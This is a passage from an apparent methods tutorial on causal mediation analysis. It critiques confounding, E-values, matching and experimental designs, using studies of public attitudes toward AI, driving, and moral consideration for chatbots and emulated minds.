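| Partial correlation | −0.07 | 0.29 |
| Correlation that one hidden cause would need with each variable | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The last row assumes that the hidden cause is equally strongly related to both variables, so the required correlation is the square root of the partial correlation. A trait that correlated at 0.27 with driving worry and at −0.27 with enthusiasm for AI would account for the whole first path. Correlations of about 0.21 would make the path non-significant. Without the first path there is no indirect effect, however strong the second path is.

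Anxiety is an obvious possible confounder, since anxious people may worry more about both other drivers and AI. Rafe and Das mention neuroticism, general risk aversion and experience of crashes. Answering habits could also contribute. In two of the seven AI items, respondents rate their concern about a particular risk, so people who tend to choose the strongest answer would look more worried about driving and less enthusiastic about AI.

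A second paper attributes the same relationship to a common cause. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used the same survey and four of the same AI items, but started from views on AI and treated views on driving as the outcome. They sorted 5,255 respondents into four groups by their answers to nine questions about AI. The group most alarmed about AI, 29% of the sample, also rated all six driving problems as more serious than the other groups did. On a scale where 1 means a major problem and 3 means no problem, this group's average rating for cellphone distraction was 1.19, compared with 1.45 for the group least concerned about AI.

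Rafe and colleagues interpret this pattern with the Cultural Theory of Risk, according to which people's worries about different hazards go together because they reflect underlying worldviews:

driving worry ← worldview → concern about AI

If this diagram is complete, making local roads safer would not change anyone's enthusiasm for AI, and the indirect effect in the mediation paper is zero. If worldviews and driving worry both affect views on AI, the true first path is weaker than −0.075. The survey data fit all of these possibilities.

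### What an E-value of 1.16 means

An E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, expresses a threshold for hidden confounding as a risk ratio. A risk ratio (RR) of 2 means that an outcome is twice as common in one group as in another. For an observed risk ratio above 1:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the observed risk ratio is 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden confounder could explain away the association if, after adjustment for the measured covariates, it were related to both the cause and the outcome by risk ratios of 3.41 each. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger. An E-value of 1, the lowest possible, means there is no association to explain.

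Rafe and Das report an E-value of 1.16 for the indirect effect and 1.12 for the end of its confidence interval nearer to zero. Working backwards, 1.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of only about 1.02. This is what we would expect from an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, using the common approximation for continuous outcomes:

RR ≈ exp(0.91 × effect in standard deviations)

A confounder needn't be strong to reach a ratio of 1.16. An anxious temperament would reach it if 58% of people with high driving worry had one, compared with 50% of the rest.

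The paper calls this threshold moderate and says it exceeds most of the associations with the measured covariates, but the associations with gender are above it. With the other variables held constant, women scored 0.243 points lower than men on enthusiasm for AI and 0.257 points lower on ratings of AI driving. The same approximation converts these differences to risk ratios of about 1.25 and 1.23. An unmeasured trait as closely related to both variables as gender is would therefore pass the threshold.

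A single E-value is also awkward for an indirect effect, because the formula is for one association and an indirect effect is the product of two. A hidden cause needs to explain away only one of them to explain away the indirect effect. For a difference of one standard deviation, the E-values would be about 1.3 for the first path and 1.9 for the second. The lower value is the more useful threshold, and it applies to the path that the analysis of ρ leaves out.

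### Matching on the same covariates

Rafe and Das also used propensity score matching. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of being in a group, given their measured covariates. They split respondents at the median of driving worry, then paired people from the high and low groups who had similar propensity scores. In the matched sample of 4,524 people, the two groups had similar covariates and the indirect effect was −0.022. They call this "quasi-experimental corroboration".

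Unlike random assignment, matching balances the groups only on the covariates that go into the score. Suppose 60% of the high-worry group and 40% of the low-worry group are anxious people, and anxiety is unrelated to the covariates. After matching, the groups will have the same mix of ages, genders and incomes, but about 60% and 40% will still be anxious people. With random assignment, both percentages would be close to 50%.

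As Imai and colleagues point out, regression and matching rely on the same assumption, that no omitted variable affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Since the two methods used the same covariates here, they would give similar results even if both were badly biased. Matching also did nothing for the second path, because it made people with high and low driving worry comparable, but not people with high and low enthusiasm for AI.

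Matching can deal with a different problem, which is that the regression's assumptions may be wrong. The regression assumes, for example, that each step up in age group changes enthusiasm by the same amount. If that is badly wrong, the regression may not fully remove the influence of age. Matched groups have similar ages, so the assumption matters less. The agreement between −0.025 and −0.022 suggests that such errors aren't producing the result.

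The choice of covariates limits both methods. Most of the twelve covariates are demographic traits and familiarity with technology. Together with driving worry and driving frequency, these explain only 7.3% of the variance in enthusiasm for AI, so unmeasured causes could explain much of the rest. Two other covariates, confidence that companies will use AI responsibly and the perceived likelihood that AI will cause major harm, overlap so much with enthusiasm for AI that they may be part of the mediator rather than causes of it.

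### Stability and a test of the theory

Several of the other checks show that the result doesn't depend on minor decisions. Filling in missing answers by multiple imputation, which replaces each one with a range of plausible values, gave an indirect effect of −0.024. Treating the four answers about AI driving as ordered categories instead of equally spaced numbers didn't change the signs of the main coefficients. The second path was almost identical among urban, suburban and rural respondents (0.337 to 0.339). The first path was −0.095 in suburbs and −0.083 in rural areas, but only −0.043 and not statistically significant in cities.

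These findings are useful for describing the correlations, but they do little to rule out confounding, because a hidden cause that works the same way everywhere produces the same coefficients everywhere. For example, a liking for technology could make people in both cities and the countryside more enthusiastic about AI and more willing to trust an AI driver.

The reported results for the full sample and for each gender can't all be right. The authors report that neither path was significant among men or among women, and suggest that the smaller samples had too little statistical power. But if the t-value of the second path is 21.53 in the full sample, it should be around 15 in each half, which is still highly significant.

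The most informative check used ratings of AI in other tasks. If bad drivers make AI drivers look better by comparison, worry about driving should have a direct effect on ratings of AI driving, but not on ratings of AI in unrelated jobs. Respondents answered the same question about several of these jobs.

| Task | Direct effect of driving worry on rating of AI |
|---|---|
| Driving someone from place to place | 0.041 |
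| Writing a news story | 0.073 |
| Deciding on parole | −0.029 |
| Medical diagnosis, hiring, loans | not significant |

The effect on news writing was at least as large as the effect on driving. Dangerous roads are not a reason to prefer AI journalists, so something else probably links driving worry to the news-writing rating, and it may also link driving worry to the driving rating. Rafe and Das see partial support for their theory and suggest that driving worry reflects a broader attitude to safety and risk. That is reasonable, but it makes the broader attitude a possible common cause of driving worry and ratings of AI.

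Unlike reversing the arrows, this check could have produced evidence against the theory, and it partly did. An effect on driving alone would have ruled out confounders that affect opinions of AI in general, but not those specific to cars, such as having been in a crash.

### Pooling 40 studies

Combining many surveys might seem to help support a mediation claim that one survey can't. In *The Role of Trust and Attitudes In the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) examined 40 studies with meta-analytic structural equation modelling, which usually involves averaging the studies' correlations and then fitting a path model to the averages. They report that perceived usefulness and expected performance influenced acceptance of AI indirectly, and call trust and attitudes "key mediators".

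The estimate from each study can be thought of as a sum:

estimate = true effect + bias common to all studies + bias particular to this study + chance error

Averaging 40 studies of equal size reduces the chance error by a factor of about six (√40). It also reduces biases particular to individual studies if they point in different directions. It does not reduce a bias that all the studies share, so pooling them narrows the interval around a wrong estimate, just as enlarging a single biased study would.

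Studies that used similar questionnaires probably share a bias. People who like technology will tend to call an AI product useful, say they trust it and say they intend to use it, whatever the country or product. So will people who readily agree with survey statements. The averaged correlations also allow as many equivalent models as the correlations from a single study. For example, people may trust AI because they find it useful, or find it useful because they trust it enough to rely on it.

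Pooling does give a more precise estimate of how strongly these attitudes are correlated, and it can show whether the correlations hold for different products and populations. It could also provide evidence about causes if the studies had different designs. If some had randomised what people learned about a product's usefulness, or had measured trust months before intention to use it, the researchers could compare those studies' results with those of the one-off surveys. A large gap would suggest that the surveys share a bias.

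## Is it enough to randomise the first cause and measure the mediator?

Many experiments on attitudes use a measured-mediator design, in which researchers randomise the first cause but only measure the mediator. If they randomly assign the article about an AI accident, they can estimate its effect on perceived risk and its total effect on support for regulation. Randomisation fixes the weakest part of the driving study, in which researchers did not randomise how much people worried about local roads.

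Randomising which article people read does not identify the effect of perceived risk on support for regulation, because readers of the same article may still differ in perceived risk for reasons that also affect how much regulation they want.

### Taking the perspective of an emulated worker

In *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, Ladak, Wilks and Anthis tested whether people care more about an artificial mind after trying to imagine how it feels. In their second study, 273 US adults read about a future in which engineers create human-level AIs, called emulations, by scanning human brains. Everyone then read a story about an emulation that works in a factory, suffers from the conditions there and is eventually shut down as obsolete. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the emulation's perspective while reading, to stay objective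 and detached, or to read without special instructions.

Participants then rated how much they had felt six emotions, such as compassion and tenderness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a measure of empathy. Participants also chose one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to show how connected they felt to the emulation (self-other overlap). Finally, they rated how much moral consideration ("moral concern" in the paper) they should show emulations. All three scales ran from 1 to 7.

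| Average rating | Take its perspective | No instructions | Stay objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| Moral consideration | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

Compared with perspective taking, instructions to stay objective lowered empathy and overlap by about half a point each. Moral consideration hardly differed between the groups, but the study could have missed a modest effect. Each group had about 90 people, and the 95% interval for the difference in moral consideration between staying objective and perspective taking runs from about −0.4 to 0.6 points.

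Ladak and colleagues then analysed empathy and overlap as simultaneous mediators. The next table gives their standardised estimates for staying objective compared with perspective taking. The last column converts these to points on the seven-point scale, using the published averages and standard deviations.

| Effect on moral consideration | Standardised | In points |
|---|---|---|
| Through empathy (−0.17 × 0.43) | −0.07 | −0.29 |
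| Through overlap (−0.14 × 0.31) | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Direct | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Total | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Both indirect effects and the direct effect were statistically significant, but the total effect was not. The paper concludes that perspective taking improves moral attitudes through empathy and overlap, and that staying objective improves them in some other way.

### Two effects that cancel, or none

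This pattern, in which an indirect and a direct effect have opposite signs, is called competitive mediation. The term comes from *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny* (Zhao, Lynch and Chen, 2010), and Kenny calls the same pattern inconsistent mediation. One of the paper's authors explained in a comment on the blog Decision Science News that the sign of an unexplained direct effect can be a clue to a mediator the researchers left out, and that omitted variables can also bias results that look like a simple indirect effect.

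Ladak and colleagues suggest that the missing mediator may be moral reasoning. People who stay objective may think more carefully about their values and decide that it doesn't matter morally whether a mind runs on a brain or a computer. This would raise moral consideration while the loss of empathy lowered it.

A shared cause of empathy and moral consideration would produce the same signs. Some participants may have believed before the study that a digital mind could suffer and would deserve protection. Whichever instructions they received, they would probably feel more empathy for the emulation and give it more moral consideration. The regression would overstate the effect of empathy. By the bias formula given earlier, the same error would appear in the direct effect with the opposite sign.

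The group averages fix the total effect at 0.09 points, so the direct effect is that total minus the indirect effects. The next table shows how the direct and indirect effects change if only part of the relationship between the two mediators and moral consideration is causal.

| Causal share of the mediators' slopes | Indirect effects combined | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.46 | 0.55 |
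| Half | −0.23 | 0.32 |
| None | 0 | 0.09 |

The data fit all three rows equally well. If half of each slope is causal, the direct effect is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. If none is, the instructions changed what people felt while reading but had almost no effect on their moral views. Because the total effect is close to zero, any negative indirect effect implies a positive direct effect, so the positive direct effect is not separate evidence that objectivity helps.

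The last row requires a very strong shared cause. The published correlations imply that a single hidden trait would have to correlate at about 0.83 with empathy, 0.77 with overlap and 0.74 with moral consideration. General kindness is unlikely to be that closely related to all three. An existing opinion about digital minds might come closer, because it is almost the same attitude as the outcome, and a habit of choosing high numbers could also contribute. The middle row requires a much weaker shared cause.

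Other results in the paper count against the idea that objectivity has its own benefit. On a five-point scale, people told to stay objective rated their focus on objectivity at 3.72, compared with 3.39 in the perspective-taking group, a difference that was not significant. Their focus on the emulation's feelings differed far more (2.71 compared with 3.80). The instruction seems mainly to have turned attention away from feelings, which need not lead to more careful reasoning. In the model, people given no instructions also show a direct effect of 0.07 (not significant), half that of staying objective, although they had not been asked to be objective.

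Near-perfect cancellation would also be a coincidence. In the first study, 271 people received the same kinds of instructions before reading about a farmed pig. Across that study's three outcomes and the emulation study's two, the standardised total effect of staying objective was always within 0.07 of zero. Opposing mechanisms would have had to nearly cancel all five times, whereas we would expect effects near zero if the instructions don't affect moral views. The five results are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be, because each study measured several outcomes in the same participants.

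### What could separate the explanations

In the first of three sensitivity checks, Ladak and colleagues controlled for average moral consideration for dogs, other people, farmed pigs, rocks, trees and family. This didn't materially change any coefficient in the emulation study, but it reduced the effects in the pig study by about a third. The check is useful because people who are generally compassionate, or who give high ratings throughout, should also score high on that average. But it could miss the influence of a specific belief about digital minds, which might not affect ratings of dogs and trees.

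The second check added personal distress, such as feeling upset or disturbed, as a third mediator. The instructions had no significant effect on distress. With distress included, the indirect effect through empathy was no longer significant for substratism, the study's other outcome, but remained significant for moral consideration of emulations. The third check controlled for distress, demographics, diet, pet ownership and political views. The estimates fell slightly, and the indirect effect on moral consideration through overlap was no longer significant. None of the controls measured what participants thought about artificial minds before they read the story.

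The paper acknowledges that an unobserved variable could explain both the mediators and the moral attitudes, and it recommends caution about causal interpretations. Its conclusion still suggests that objectivity and perspective taking may help expand the moral circle.

A repeat of the experiment could measure participants' moral consideration for emulations before they read the story. If prior opinions were the shared cause, adjusting for them would shrink the slopes of empathy and overlap, and the direct effect would fall towards 0.09 points. If the slopes barely changed, the authors' explanation would be more plausible. Asking the question just before the story might encourage people to repeat their first answer, so asking it a week or more earlier would be safer.

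Researchers could also test the proposed reasoning directly by asking a random group to consider whether the material a mind is made of should matter morally, without telling them to ignore the emulation's feelings. If this reasoning raises moral consideration, that group should score higher than people given no instructions. Randomisation would identify this effect without adjustment for empathy. To find out what empathy does, researchers would need to change it separately, in a manipulated-mediator design.

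### Adjusting for what the treatment changed

In the emulation study, the direct effect comes from comparing people with equal empathy who received different instructions. These people probably differ in other ways, like the two calculus students in Simonsohn's example, because someone who feels deep sympathy despite trying to stay detached is likely to be more sympathetic to begin with. Holding empathy constant therefore undoes the balance that random assignment created.

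Mediation analysis is only one way to make this mistake. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 experimental papers published between 2012 and 2014 in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, the researchers adjusted for variables that the treatment could have changed, or selected participants on such variables. Only six used a mediation technique. Others dropped people who failed a manipulation check or an attention check after the treatment. In nine papers, the researchers' own analyses showed that the treatment had changed a variable they conditioned on.

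Researchers running experiments about AI may be similarly tempted to exclude sceptical participants. Participants in the emulation study found the story rather hard to believe, with an average rating of 2.51 out of 5. Excluding the most sceptical readers would leave different kinds of people in each group if imagining the emulation's feelings made the story more believable. Ladak and colleagues did not exclude these readers, and no one in the study failed the attention checks.

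### Showing only that the mediator moved

Researchers who distrust mediation analysis often show that a treatment changed a possible mediator and offer this as evidence of the mechanism, without estimating the mediator's effect on the outcome. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an intermediate outcome test. They examined 487 empirical papers published in three leading political science journals in 2022 and 2023 and found 161 that tested a mechanism. Roughly 40% of these used an intermediate outcome test, while only 16 papers used formal mediation analysis.

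If the treatment did not change the mediator, researchers tend to rule out the mechanism. If it did, they often treat the mechanism as likely. Blackwell and colleagues prove that random assignment alone justifies neither conclusion, because people can respond differently both to the treatment and to the mediator. When the mediator and the outcome each have only two values:

indirect effect = share who gain the mediator × its effect on them − share who lose the mediator × its effect on them

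Two invented experiments with the accident article, each with 100 readers, show how the test can fail. Some readers might worry less after reading the article, perhaps because it describes how quickly engineers fixed the fault.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers the article worries | 20, all of whom support regulation only if worried | 20, whose support does not depend on worry |
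| Readers the article reassures | 20, whose support does not depend on worry | None |
| Average effect on worry | 0 | 20 percentage points |
| Indirect effect on support | 20 percentage points | 0 |

In Experiment A, the test would miss a mechanism that changed the views of a fifth of the readers, and in Experiment B it would suggest one that does not exist. A separate study showing that worry increases support on average wouldn't solve the problem in Experiment B, because worry might affect support only among people the article didn't make more worried.

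To rule out a mechanism, researchers need to assume that the treatment moves the mediator in the same direction for everyone it affects. Blackwell and colleagues call this assumption monotonic mediator response, and relying on such an assumption without stating it "assumption smuggling". Monotonic mediator response would exclude Experiment A, because no reader could become less worried. A zero average effect on worry would then mean that the article worried nobody, and a small average effect would limit the indirect effect to at most the same size. The assumption does not exclude Experiment B, so the test still can't establish a mechanism.

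The paper applies this argument to a 2023 experiment by Kalla and Broockman, in which people read and summarised a story about an undocumented immigrant or a transgender person. After splitting each measure at its median, Blackwell and colleagues found that the story reduced prejudice by 3 percentage points and increased concern about the group's suffering by 4. If we assume only random assignment, the indirect effect through this concern could be from −39 to 50 points. Under monotonic mediator response, the range is −5 to about 4 points, which includes both no mediation and complete mediation.

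These ranges are wide partly because the method allows for any individual response, however extreme. An indirect effect of 50 points is possible but hardly plausible when the story changed concern by only 4 points on average. Randomisation alone supports only these ranges, but a researcher who can defend further assumptions about how people respond may be able to narrow them.

Blackwell and colleagues recommend stating the monotonicity assumption and checking it with causal forests, a machine-learning method that estimates a treatment's effect in many subgroups. An effect in the wrong direction in any subgroup contradicts the assumption. They found wrong-direction estimates for all four mediators in the prejudice experiment. In a Chilean experiment in which students toured a museum about the Pinochet dictatorship, they found none for the negative emotions they examined. The check can wrongly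 suggest a violation, because when the average effect is as small as 4 points, some subgroup estimates may fall below zero by chance. It can also miss a real one, because a positive estimate can hide individuals whose response was negative.

Researchers can also set a limit on the share of people who respond in the wrong direction. If that share is at most 5%, for instance, and the average effect on the mediator is zero, the indirect effect must lie between −10 and 10 percentage points. Researchers can then report how large the share would have to be to change their conclusion.

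The paper also suggests that researchers stop estimating direct and indirect effects. They can instead work out what else would be true if their explanation were correct and its rivals were not, then test those predictions. Kalla and Broockman did this by comparing several ways of telling a story. The comparison gave them evidence about why stories reduce prejudice, and they didn't need a mediation analysis to get it.

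A randomised experiment with a measured mediator can also provide evidence that the mediator does not explain the whole effect. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) develops tests of the claim that a treatment works only through one or more specified mediators. If the claim is rejected, the method gives a minimum for how many of the people whose mediator did not change were still affected by the treatment. Such a result would show that the treatment works at least partly in some other way, but the original mediator might still matter.

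### Mechanism claims in two AI experiments

*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2026) studied what parents of teenagers think about AI in schoolwork. In the main experiment, 993 American parents read that AI improves performance on writing tasks. A random half also read that students who had learned with GPT later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning without it. This warning made parents' beliefs about AI's effects on thinking skills 0.43 standard deviations more negative. It also raised the share who would prefer that no student use AI from 44% to 57%, but had almost no effect on what parents would pay for their own child's AI subscription.

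Because the researchers randomised the warning, its effects on beliefs and on support for a ban are both credible. But the design doesn't establish that the change in beliefs caused the change in support, because the warning may also have suggested to some parents that experts disapprove of AI in schools, or that supporting a ban was the responsible answer.

The same paper uses null results to reject a mechanism. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more for the subscription in a scenario where 80% of other teenagers used AI than in one where 20% did. They might have taken popularity as a sign of quality, which economists call social learning. But when the researchers told parents in another experiment that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, the higher figure did not significantly change how good they thought the product was. According to the discussion section, the tests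 "rule out social learning", while the more cautious conclusion in the results section is that social learning is not the main driver. Ruling it out would require a sample large enough to exclude a small effect. It would also require that popularity never lower a parent's opinion of the product, and some parents may associate popular AI tools with cheating.

Bursztyn and colleagues strengthen their case by also testing another prediction. If popularity made AI seem better, it should have reduced support for a ban, but it did not significantly reduce support in two experiments. When the researchers asked parents why they supported a ban but let their own child use AI, the most common type of answer, given by about 20%, was that children who don't use AI would fall behind.

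*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an April 2026 experiment that combines random assignment with formal mediation analysis. Each of 635 Chinese adults saw one of 12 mock posts on the social media platform Weibo for 40 seconds. The posts described either a visible or an invisible risk of AI and came from one of six sources: an AI, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after seeing the post. They also answered questions about how credible they found the information and how much they feared AI.

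Random assignment identifies the average effects of the type of risk and the source on participants' reactions to the post. The comparison between visible and invisible risks can use all 635 people, while each of the 12 versions has only about 53. Measuring trust beforehand is an advantage over the emulation study because a researcher estimating whether fear reduces trust can compare frightened and calm readers who trusted AI equally at the start. This removes much of the confounding from a general dislike of AI.

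Perceived credibility remains a problem for an analysis with fear as the mediator:

post → credibility → fear → trust in AI

credibility → trust in AI

Readers who believe a warning may become more afraid, and they may also lose trust in AI because they have learned something bad about it. Credibility would then be a confounder that the post itself had changed, like distrust of companies in the earlier example. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues found in simulations that leaving out such a variable biases the estimates (*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, 2020). As with distrust, adjusting for credibility in the usual way does not solve the problem. Randomising the source does not solve it either, because the source is likely to change how credible readers find the warning.

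## What can be learned by changing the mediator itself?

People may give more moral consideration to a chatbot with an emotional voice than to one with a flat voice, perhaps because the emotional voice makes them see feelings in the chatbot. To test this, researchers could record the same script in both voices and randomly assign each participant to hear one. The link between perceived feelings and moral consideration could still be confounded, so a manipulated-mediator design randomly changes whether people see feelings in the chatbot.

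### Separate experiments on the voice and on perceived feelings

The simplest design uses two experiments with different participants. In the first, researchers randomise the voice and ask participants whether the chatbot has feelings. In the second, everyone hears the same voice and is randomly assigned to read either that engineers have found signs of feeling in the chatbot or that they have found none. The researchers then ask whether it matters, for the chatbot's own sake, how it is treated.

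Suppose 50% of people see feelings in the chatbot after hearing the emotional voice, compared with 20% after the flat one. Suppose also that everyone believes the text, and that 70% grant the chatbot moral consideration after reading that it feels, compared with 20% after reading that it doesn't. Multiplying the two effects gives an apparent indirect effect of 0.30 × 50 = 15 percentage points.

The teaching notes *Part 5* illustrate this design with two studies of race and job interviews. In the second, the researchers trained interviewers to behave coldly towards White applicants, which made the applicants perform worse. According to the notes, the two studies together "established a causal chain" from race through coldness to performance. But that conclusion is about Black applicants, who might react to coldness more or less strongly than the White applicants in the second study.

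Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto warn in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (2013) that two such experiments generally do not identify the indirect effect, even when each is flawless.

### Three problems with changing a belief

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?*, describe three difficulties that remain after researchers start to manipulate mediators.

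Researchers can change a belief only by giving people something to read, hear or do, which may change other beliefs too. A text saying that a chatbot has feelings may also make it seem more intelligent, or lead participants to think the researchers want them to sympathize with it. The design therefore needs an exclusion restriction, the assumption that the manipulation affects the outcome only through the variable it was meant to change. If 20 of the text's 50 points come from making the chatbot seem more intelligent, perceived feelings contribute only 30, and the indirect effect falls from 15 points to 9. Researchers can ask participants how intelligent the chatbot seems and rewrite the text if it affects their answers, but they can check only the beliefs they think of.

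A manipulation may also change the beliefs of only some people. Many will refuse to believe that a chatbot feels, whatever they read, so the experiment shows the effect of perceived feelings only among those whom the text persuades. The voice may persuade different people. Suppose that perceiving feelings in a chatbot raises moral consideration by 50 points among people who trust engineers but by only 10 points among people who respond to tone of voice. If the text persuades only the first group and the voice persuades only the second, which makes up 30% of participants, the true indirect effect of the voice is 3 points (30% of 10). Combining the results of the two experiments would give 15 points (30% of 50).

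Finally, averages may hide differences in effects between people. Suppose participants rate perceived feelings and moral consideration on scales. For half of them, the emotional voice raises perceived feelings by one point, and each point of perceived feelings raises moral consideration by one point. The other half find the voice fake, so it lowers perceived feelings by one point. They also find the idea of a feeling machine threatening, so each point of perceived feelings lowers moral consideration by one point.

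| Participants | Effect of voice on perceived feelings (a) | Effect of perceived feelings on moral consideration (b) | Indirect effect (ab) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second half | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both experiments would find an average effect of zero, and the researchers would conclude that perceived feelings play no part. Yet the voice raises every participant's moral consideration by one point, entirely through perceived feelings. The simulation in *Topics III*, in which a regression gave the true mediator a coefficient of zero, has the same structure. In general:

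average of ab = average a × average b + covariance of a and b

The covariance measures whether people with a larger a also tend to have a larger b, and separate experiments provide no information about it. It can give the average indirect effect the opposite sign from the product of the average a and the average b. If half of the participants have a = 3 and b = −1, and the other half have a = −1 and b = 3, both averages are 1, so their product is 1, but the average indirect effect is −3.

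Such extreme patterns are unlikely, but milder ones matter too. If a and b are both 0.8 for half of the participants and both 0.2 for the rest, multiplying their averages gives 0.25, but the true average of their product is 0.34.

### The parallel design

The parallel design, which Imai and colleagues analyse, can overcome the problem shown in the previous table. Researchers randomly split participants into two groups. In one group they randomise only the voice, then measure perceived feelings and moral consideration. In the other they randomise both the voice and the text about feelings, then measure moral consideration. The next table shows possible results, again assuming that everyone believes the text.

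| Share granting moral consideration | Flat voice | Emotional voice | Effect of voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Text says the chatbot has no feelings | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Text says the chatbot has feelings | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The voice has a total effect of 20 points. With perceived feelings fixed, its effect is 5 points, so the indirect effect appears to be 15 points.

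This subtraction requires the exclusion restriction. It also requires no interaction, meaning that the voice's direct effect on each person is the same whether or not that person sees feelings in the chatbot. Under these assumptions, a and b can vary freely. In the example with opposite effects, the total effect is 1 and the effect with perceived feelings fixed is 0, so the parallel design correctly gives an indirect effect of 1.

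The no-interaction assumption has to hold for each person, but the table supports it only on average, because the voice has an average effect of 5 points with either text. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the assumption holds on average but not for each person. In a chatbot version of their example, seeing feelings in the chatbot makes half of the people grant it moral consideration if the voice is emotional but withhold it if the voice is flat. The other half do the reverse. These interactions cancel out on average, so the subtraction gives an indirect effect of 0, although the true indirect effect with the emotional voice is 1, the largest possible value.

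Without the no-interaction assumption, the data only give bounds, the lowest and highest values that the indirect effect could have. The unknown quantity is the share of people who would grant moral consideration if they heard the emotional voice but believed what the flat voice would have led them to believe. After the flat voice, 20% think the chatbot has feelings. The unknown share is at most 45%, if all of these people would grant moral consideration, along with the 25% who grant it to an emotional-sounding chatbot that they think has no feelings. It is at least 5%, if the 20% are all among that 25% and would grant moral consideration only if they thought the chatbot had no feelings. Since 50% grant it after hearing the emotional voice without a text, the indirect effect is between 5 and 45 percentage points. The effect is therefore positive, but its size remains largely unknown.

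Knoch and colleagues (2006) studied whether people reject unfair offers of money, using magnetic pulses to change activity in a brain region that may control this response. Imai and colleagues consider the exclusion restriction fairly credible here, because all participants wore the same device and did not know whether it was stimulating them. But changing the activity had less effect when the offer was fair, so the no-interaction assumption looks doubtful. The exclusion restriction is usually less credible in surveys, because participants know what they have just read.

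In the published discussion of the paper, Guanglei Hong proposes a version that does not assume there are no interactions. Researchers first learn how background characteristics predict whether people believe the AI has feelings after hearing each voice. In the second group, they assign each person's belief at random, with probabilities that match these predictions, and reweight the results. This works only to the extent that the characteristics capture how people who believe the AI has feelings differ from those who don't.

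### Testing the same person twice

In a crossover design, researchers try to observe the missing outcome directly. Each participant first hears the flat voice, says whether the chatbot has feelings, and rates how much moral consideration it deserves. The same person later hears the emotional voice, with a text that keeps their belief about feelings as it was, and rates the chatbot again. The second rating shows how that person responds to the emotional voice with the belief that the flat voice produced. Researchers can then compare the average second rating with the average rating from people who heard the emotional voice first. The difference is the average indirect effect, estimated without the no-interaction assumption.

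The design instead assumes that nothing carries over from one session to the next. Someone who has heard the flat voice may find the emotional one more striking by contrast, or may want their answers to seem consistent. Researchers can check part of this by leaving a random subgroup without a text in the second session. If these people respond differently from those who heard the same voice first, something has carried over.

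When the mediator is on paper, Imai and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using different people for the two measurements. For example, to separate the effects of race and qualifications on hiring, researchers could take real résumés from Black applicants, put White-sounding names on some copies and send each version to different employers. The qualifications then stay the same. Researchers can't do this with a belief about a chatbot's feelings, because they can't copy it from one participant to another.

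### Nudging people towards a belief

Participants may notice the purpose of a text that flatly states whether a chatbot has feelings. In an encouragement design, researchers instead use a subtler nudge and accept that it will change only some people's minds. For example, they might ask a random half of participants, without mentioning AI, to write about a time they could tell from someone's voice how that person felt.

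Suppose this task raises the share of people who see feelings in the chatbot by 15 percentage points and the share who grant it moral consideration by 6. If the task affects moral consideration only through perceived feelings, and doesn't make anyone less likely to see them, then seeing feelings raises the share who grant moral consideration by 6 / 15, or 40 percentage points, among the people the task persuades, whom statisticians call compliers.

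Dividing by a small number magnifies any violation of the exclusion restriction. If the writing task also puts people in a compassionate mood, and that mood accounts for 3 of the 6 points, the true effect of perceived feelings is 3 / 15, or only 20 points. A subtle nudge makes the exclusion restriction more believable, but because it changes perceived feelings less, a small violation biases the estimate more.

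The other assumption, that the nudge doesn't shift anyone's mediator in the opposite direction from the one intended, can also fail. Imai and colleagues discuss using a writing task to increase anxiety in Brader and colleagues' immigration experiment. Writing about a frightening event might calm some people instead, because expressing an emotion can relieve it.

The 40-point estimate is the effect of perceived feelings on compliers, not the indirect effect of the voice. Researchers can learn about the indirect effect by combining the nudge with a randomised voice, but in general this gives only bounds on the effect. Imai and colleagues compared the designs in a simulated population consistent with the results of the immigration experiment. In that population, the true indirect effect of the threatening story through anxiety, with the story itself held fixed, was 30.1 percentage points.

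| Design | Bounds on the indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Measured mediator | −17.5 to 82.5 points |
| Parallel, without the no-interaction assumption | 9.0 to 69.3 points |
| Parallel with encouragement | 2.6 to 71.8 points |

Both manipulated-mediator designs show that the effect is positive, and nudging anxiety works almost as well as controlling it directly. In the simulation, the true indirect effect with the control story held fixed was −4.5 points, but the bounds included zero in every design, so none of the designs could establish its sign.

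### Blocking the mediator

Some researchers hold the mediator fixed and test whether the treatment still works. *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis* gives the example of a therapy that may reduce anxiety by changing harmful patterns of thought. If blocking that change removes the benefit, this is evidence that the therapy works through it.

*Why are the Relatively Deprived Reluctant to Improve Themselves?* describes an experiment that randomised whether people felt worse off than others. The experiment also led some people to believe that their chances of moving up economically were high, led others to believe they were low, and left the rest with their existing beliefs. The researchers predicted that feeling deprived would reduce people's interest in self-improvement when it could change their beliefs about moving up, but would have little or no effect when the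 experiment had fixed those beliefs.

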